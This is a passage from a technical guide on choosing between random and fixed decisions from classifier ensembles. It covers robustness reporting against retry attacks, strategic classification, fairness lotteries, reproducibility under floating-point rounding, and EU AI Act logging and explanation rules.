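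*MemGuard* (2019), a defence against attempts to find out whose data a model was trained on, rounds each input value before hashing, so that slight changes to the input usually produce the same seed. But a small change can still push a value across the edge of a rounding block. If the operator rounds brightness to blocks of 16 steps and the values are evenly spread, about 360 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image are next to an edge, and moving any of them one step across it gives a new seed. Coarser rounding reduces this number, but rarely to zero.

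Using a single seed for all inputs avoids this problem, because changing the input does not change the draw. However, the ensemble then keeps misclassifying the same inputs. Ullah and Khojasteh accept this drawback in the defence they propose, as arguably better than inconsistent answers.

### What to report

For a finite ensemble, the tester can compute *p*, and so *p*ᴺ, exactly. For noise added to the input, the tester has to estimate *p*ᴺ. If *c* of *m* answers to an input were right, an unbiased estimate of *p*ᴺ is the share of all groups of *N* answers that contain no error:

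$$\binom{c}{N}\Big/\binom{m}{N}.$$

With 98 right answers out of 100, this gives 0.81 for ten tries. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate exists only if *m* is at least *N*. Raising *c*/*m* to the power *N* instead tends to give an overestimate, by a wide margin when *m* is small. For an input with *p* = 0.9, the estimate for ten tries based on a single answer averages 90%, while the true value is 35%.

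A report on a random rule needs these numbers:

- Average accuracy and worst-of-*N* accuracy for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, on unaltered images and on the most damaging altered ones, with the number of draws behind each estimate.
- The same figures for a fixed vote of the same members and for fixed seeds, with the spread over at least ten seeds.
- The number of tries that the system allows per account and in total, and the worst-of-*N* accuracy at that total.
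- The share of inputs on which *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), with the assumed values of *G* and *L*.
- Worst-of-*N* accuracy with all remedies switched on, against an attacker who changes one value by one step between tries and against one who alternates between changes that fool different members.
- The share of honest queries that the duplicate detector flags.

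## Choosing random or fixed answers in use

Attack tests measure how many errors an ensemble makes. When the inputs describe people, it also matters whom the errors harm and whether the operator can justify an answer afterwards.

A fixed vote is easy to justify because an auditor can run it again and get the same answer, and a rejected applicant can find out what would have changed the result. But it repeats its mistakes. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with the same ensemble, and 60% of the members wrongly reject a certain applicant. With a fixed vote, all ten employers reject them. If each employer instead picks one member at random and uses its answer, the chance that all ten reject them is only 0.6%. Random choice is worse for an applicant whom 40% of the members wrongly reject, because all ten employers would accept them under a fixed vote, but about four would reject them under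 random choice.

Employers often screen applicants through the same vendor. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor.

The random draw spreads errors over more people, but it can give different answers to two identical applicants, or to the same applicant on different days. Agarwal and Deshpande argue for random rules in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2022), but list this inconsistency as a practical limitation.

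### When applicants adapt to the rule

People who apply for a loan or a university place can often change their own data, for example by retaking a test. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, model this as a game. The operator publishes a rule, which may be random, and promises to follow it. Applicants then change their data, without becoming better qualified, if the increase in their chance of acceptance outweighs the effort or expense.

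#### An example with two thresholds

In one example, half of the applicants are unqualified and have a score of 1, and the other half are qualified and have a score of 2. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth, so if the operator sets a fixed threshold of 2, every unqualified applicant raises their score and is accepted. A threshold of 1 also accepts everyone. Accepting everyone is right for only half of the applicants, as is rejecting everyone, so every fixed rule is 50% accurate.

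Suppose the operator instead draws a threshold of 1 or 2 for each applicant, with equal probability. Applicants with a score of 1 get in half the time, and those with a score of 2 always do. Raising the score adds 0.5 to the chance of acceptance, which is no more than it costs, so nobody does it. The rule is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

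With two classes, some fixed vote is always at least as robust as a random draw, but this assumes that changes within the budget carry no penalty. Here applicants are penalized for changes, like the attacker in the model of Pinot and colleagues, so a random rule can do better.

The operator must match the probabilities to the cost of raising a score. If that cost is a share *c* of the value of acceptance, the operator must draw the lower threshold with probability at least 1 − *c*, and the best accuracy is (1 + *c*)/2. If the operator uses equal probabilities and *c* is actually only 0.4, every unqualified applicant raises their score, and accuracy falls back to 50%.

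#### Raising the bar instead

Randomness is less useful if the operator can set a higher threshold. In another example from Braverman and Garg, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants with at least 50 are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of the value of acceptance. A fixed threshold of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because an applicant at 49 would have to pay the full value of acceptance to reach it. But applicants at 50 and 51 have to pay to raise their scores even though they are already qualified.

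If all scores are equally common, this wasted effort averages 1% of the value of acceptance per applicant. Choosing the threshold at random from 49, 50 and 51, with equal probability, removes any reason to make the effort and lowers accuracy by only 0.67 percentage points. Braverman and Garg rate a rule by its accuracy minus the wasted effort. Under mild conditions on the effort needed to change data, they prove that the highest rating goes to some rule that gives nobody a reason to change theirs.

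#### A promise the operator wants to break

Once the unqualified applicants in the two-threshold example have decided not to pay, the operator could sort everyone perfectly by always using a threshold of 2. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that beats the best fixed one gives the operator a similar incentive to abandon it. If applicants expect the operator to do so, they pay, and the advantage disappears. Colleges have even less reason to keep a promise to randomize, because one college's rule hardly affects how applicants prepare. Braverman and Garg suggest that limiting the information an operator receives may be easier to enforce than a promise to ignore it.

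#### General conditions

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, give two conditions under which, they argue, the best random rule beats every fixed classifier in the allowed set:

- The best fixed classifier still makes errors after applicants have adapted to it.
- At least two classifiers tie for best, and no response by the applicants is optimal against both.

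They expect the second condition to hold when the data contain redundant information, so that different classifiers can rely on different features. An applicant would then have to change both sets of features to be sure of fooling whichever classifier is used.

These conditions are not sufficient. The proof assumes that applicants' best response is the one that lowers accuracy most, which is false when qualified applicants also have to adapt. Suppose they need a certificate, each of two classifiers accepts a different one, and each certificate costs 75% of what acceptance is worth. If the operator always uses the same classifier, qualified applicants buy the certificate it accepts and get in. If the operator picks between the classifiers with equal probability, one certificate costs more than a 50% chance of acceptance is worth, and two cost more than acceptance itself is worth. Qualified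 applicants therefore buy neither, and the operator rejects them all. If both classifiers also accept a few unqualified applicants, both conditions hold, but no mixture of the two is more accurate than using one alone.

Even when the conditions suggest that a random rule would be useful, the operator should try fixed combinations first. If unqualified applicants can fake either of two signals at a cost of 0.6 each, checking one signal chosen at random with equal probability deters them. A fixed rule that requires both signals also deters them, and it treats identical applicants the same way.

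#### Fairness near the threshold

Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 700, and raising a score by more than 20 points costs more than the loan is worth. An applicant at 680 pays to raise their score and gets the loan, while one at 679 doesn't try. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) proves that useful fixed thresholds always create such a jump between nearly identical people. If the lender instead picks the threshold uniformly at random between 690 and 710, the applicant at 680 has a 50% chance of getting the loan and the one at 679 has a 45% chance.

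Zuo and Khalili use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution of thresholds, with a cap on how concentrated it may be. On simulated credit scores, they cut their measure of unequal treatment from 4.4 to 0.1, while the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On the records of 18,692 law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, even the loosest cap lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587, and the strictest lowered it to 0.545.

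This kind of fairness holds only on average over the draws, so two identical applicants can still face different thresholds. Applicants in the model also respond to each threshold after it is drawn, whereas in Braverman and Garg's game they know only the probabilities. The results therefore do not show that random thresholds deter gaming.

### Lotteries for scarce goods

A random rule can also be more accurate when the operator must accept the same share of each of two groups. Agarwal and Deshpande give an example that can be worked through with eight applicants. The four in group A have identical files, and three of them are qualified. Two of the four in group D have the same file as group A, and one of those two is qualified. The other two have a weaker file and are unqualified.

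A fixed rule has to accept or reject all of group A, and therefore all of group D, which gives four errors. A random rule can accept each member of group A with probability 1/2, accept the two stronger files in group D and reject the other two. This gives three errors on average, but a coin toss decides the cases of four people with identical files.

Jain and colleagues argue that fairness often requires randomness when there are too few jobs or kidneys for everyone who deserves one. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with a claim to a good should get at least a chance of receiving it. A weighted lottery gives everyone with a claim a chance, and gives those with stronger claims a better one. If three patients have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to one kidney, a fixed ranking always gives it to the first, while a weighted lottery gives them chances of 45%, 40% and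 15%.

This argument is stronger when the model is uncertain. In a census dataset often used to predict income, 95% of people share their recorded features with people in both income classes, so no ranking based on those features can reliably separate them. The researchers propose more randomness where the model is less certain. They say in MIT News' *Study* that this often has little overall downside, but they also warn that random decisions could harm people in criminal justice.

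A random draw from an ensemble resembles a weighted lottery, because an applicant's chance equals the share of models that accept them. But that share reflects disagreement between models, not the strength of the applicant's claim. If every model has learned the same bias, a deserving applicant may have no chance. The argument for lotteries also applies only to scarce goods. A random diagnosis helps nobody if a clinic can treat everyone who has an infection.

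### A survey on random decisions by machines

Erdélyi and colleagues asked four groups about decisions by machines: 53 Australian teachers, 124 US graduates recruited online, 17 visitors to a university open day and 13 IT academics. Most agreed that computers can choose fairly at random between people of equal merit. Respondents strongly favoured having a computer choose at random which passenger to remove from a flight, but wanted more human involvement in choosing which pedestrian a car would harm. When asked about an AI judge, 43% wanted it to explain its decisions in detail, the most popular of four options.

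The survey is weak evidence that people would accept a random classifier. The teachers had just attended a workshop on classroom technology, and the online group included only graduates with household incomes of at least $50,000. The wording suggested that a random choice was sensible and that a computer would help. Erdélyi and colleagues also call two differences significant at p-values of 0.09 and 0.12, although their threshold was 0.05. More importantly, the questions covered choices between people of equal merit, not cases where one applicant is better qualified.

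### Running a random rule

1. **Use a source of randomness that outsiders cannot predict.** Erdélyi and colleagues warn that law firms might try to work out the random numbers behind an AI judge. They suggest hardware generators, which use physical processes such as thermal noise, but note that these have also proved less secure than people expected. Perfect mathematical randomness is unnecessary. A well-tested cryptographic generator with a secret seed from such hardware is enough for most systems.
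2. **Commit to the draws in advance.** The operator can publish the members' weights, a rule for assigning draws to applications, and a cryptographic hash of the seed. Revealing the seed after the round closes lets anyone check that the operator did not change the draws, which makes the promise in strategic classification more credible.
3. **Log everything that a replay needs.** This includes the input, the model version, the member drawn and the numerical settings. Recording a draw from five members takes three bits, so the draws for a million decisions fit in 400 kilobytes. The noise for 100 copies of a CIFAR image takes over a megabyte, so it is better to store the seed.
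4. **Check the frequencies.** With five equally weighted members and 10,000 decisions, each member should answer about 2,000 times, with a standard deviation of 40. A count of 2,200 would almost certainly mean a fault.
5. **Decide how appeals work.** A replay shows which member answered, but only chance explains why that member did. A new draw would give the applicant another try, with the weakness that repeated submission exploits. A fixed vote of all members, or a person, should decide the appeal.
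6. **Budget for running more than one member.** Running all five members on 1% of queries raises a random draw's average from 1 run per query to only 1.04, and shows how often the members disagree. A two-class majority vote of five can stop once three members agree, so it often needs only three or four runs.

### Checking that a fixed vote is fixed

A fixed vote can still give different answers to the same input because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. On graphics processors, the order can depend on how many queries the system processes together, so other users' traffic can change the output for the same query. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*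 (2025) describes this as the largest source of such variation in language models.

Three studies measured the effect on classification. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal values. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, studied decisions about people, such as predictions of income and hospital readmission. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers.

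| Study | What varied | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri | Batch size, with 32-bit numbers | 0 of 201,960 |
| Khatri | Batch size and number format, same text | 0.076% |
| Zhang and Chu | Three processors, with strict 32-bit arithmetic | 0 of 204,204 |
| Zhang and Chu | A faster, less precise mode on two processors | 41 and 39 of 204,204 |
| Kasa and colleagues | Padded length of the text | about 10% |

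Rounding alone rarely changed a decision, and did so mostly near ties. In the faster mode, the people whose decisions changed were partly different on the two processors. Some software turns this mode on by default.

Padding had a much larger effect because it changed the input. Systems often pad short texts with blanks so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, blanks on the left shifted the position number of every real word. Numbering only the real words removed the effect.

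Lower precision can also change the overall selection rate. When Zhang and Chu ran a model with 24 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, it selected 54% of people instead of 45% in one task. The model then passed an audit for equal treatment by sex that it had previously failed. The results were close enough to the limit that sampling error could also have changed the verdict.

Strict 32-bit arithmetic is the simplest remedy, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends 32-bit precision for reproducible research on language models. Another remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that one such method slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and still gives different results on different types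 of processor.

To check whether batch size, padded length or processor changes a vote's answers, the operator should run the same 10,000 inputs with different settings of each and compare the answers one by one. If no answer changes between two runs, the true rate of changed answers for similar inputs is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. The test should include extra inputs with nearly tied votes or scores. Comparing overall accuracy is not enough, because it understated the number of changed decisions by a factor of two to nine in Khatri's tests.

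### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance on all three. It does not explicitly require identical answers to identical inputs, so its wording does not rule out a random draw. But Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the main elements of the decision. An operator may find this hard to provide if the outcome was decided by chance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk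 systems, so the dates on which they apply may have changed.

Other laws may be stricter. Braverman and Garg mention legal restrictions under which applicants with identical features must get identical outcomes.

### Decision table

The last two rows cover special cases that take priority over the others.

| Classes | Cost of a single error | Can the operator limit retries? | Does the operator need to give reasons? | Rule to use |
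|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | High | No | Yes or no | Fixed vote |
| Any | High | Yes | Yes or no | Fixed vote, with a person deciding closely split cases |
| Any | Low | Yes or no | Yes | Fixed vote |
| Two | Low | Yes or no | No | Fixed vote with a tuned threshold, or a random draw if running all members costs too much |
| Three or more | Low | Yes | No | Random draw if it beats the best fixed vote under equally strong attacks, otherwise the fixed vote |
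| Three or more | Low | No | No | Fixed vote, unless the harm from errors simply adds up, in which case as in the row above |
| Two, and applicants pay to change their data | Moderate | Yes, one application per round | Publishing the probabilities is enough | Random threshold with draws committed in advance, if no fixed rule deters gaming |
| Two, and the good is scarce | Moderate | Yes, one entry per round | Publishing the weights is enough | Weighted lottery among people with similar or uncertain claims |
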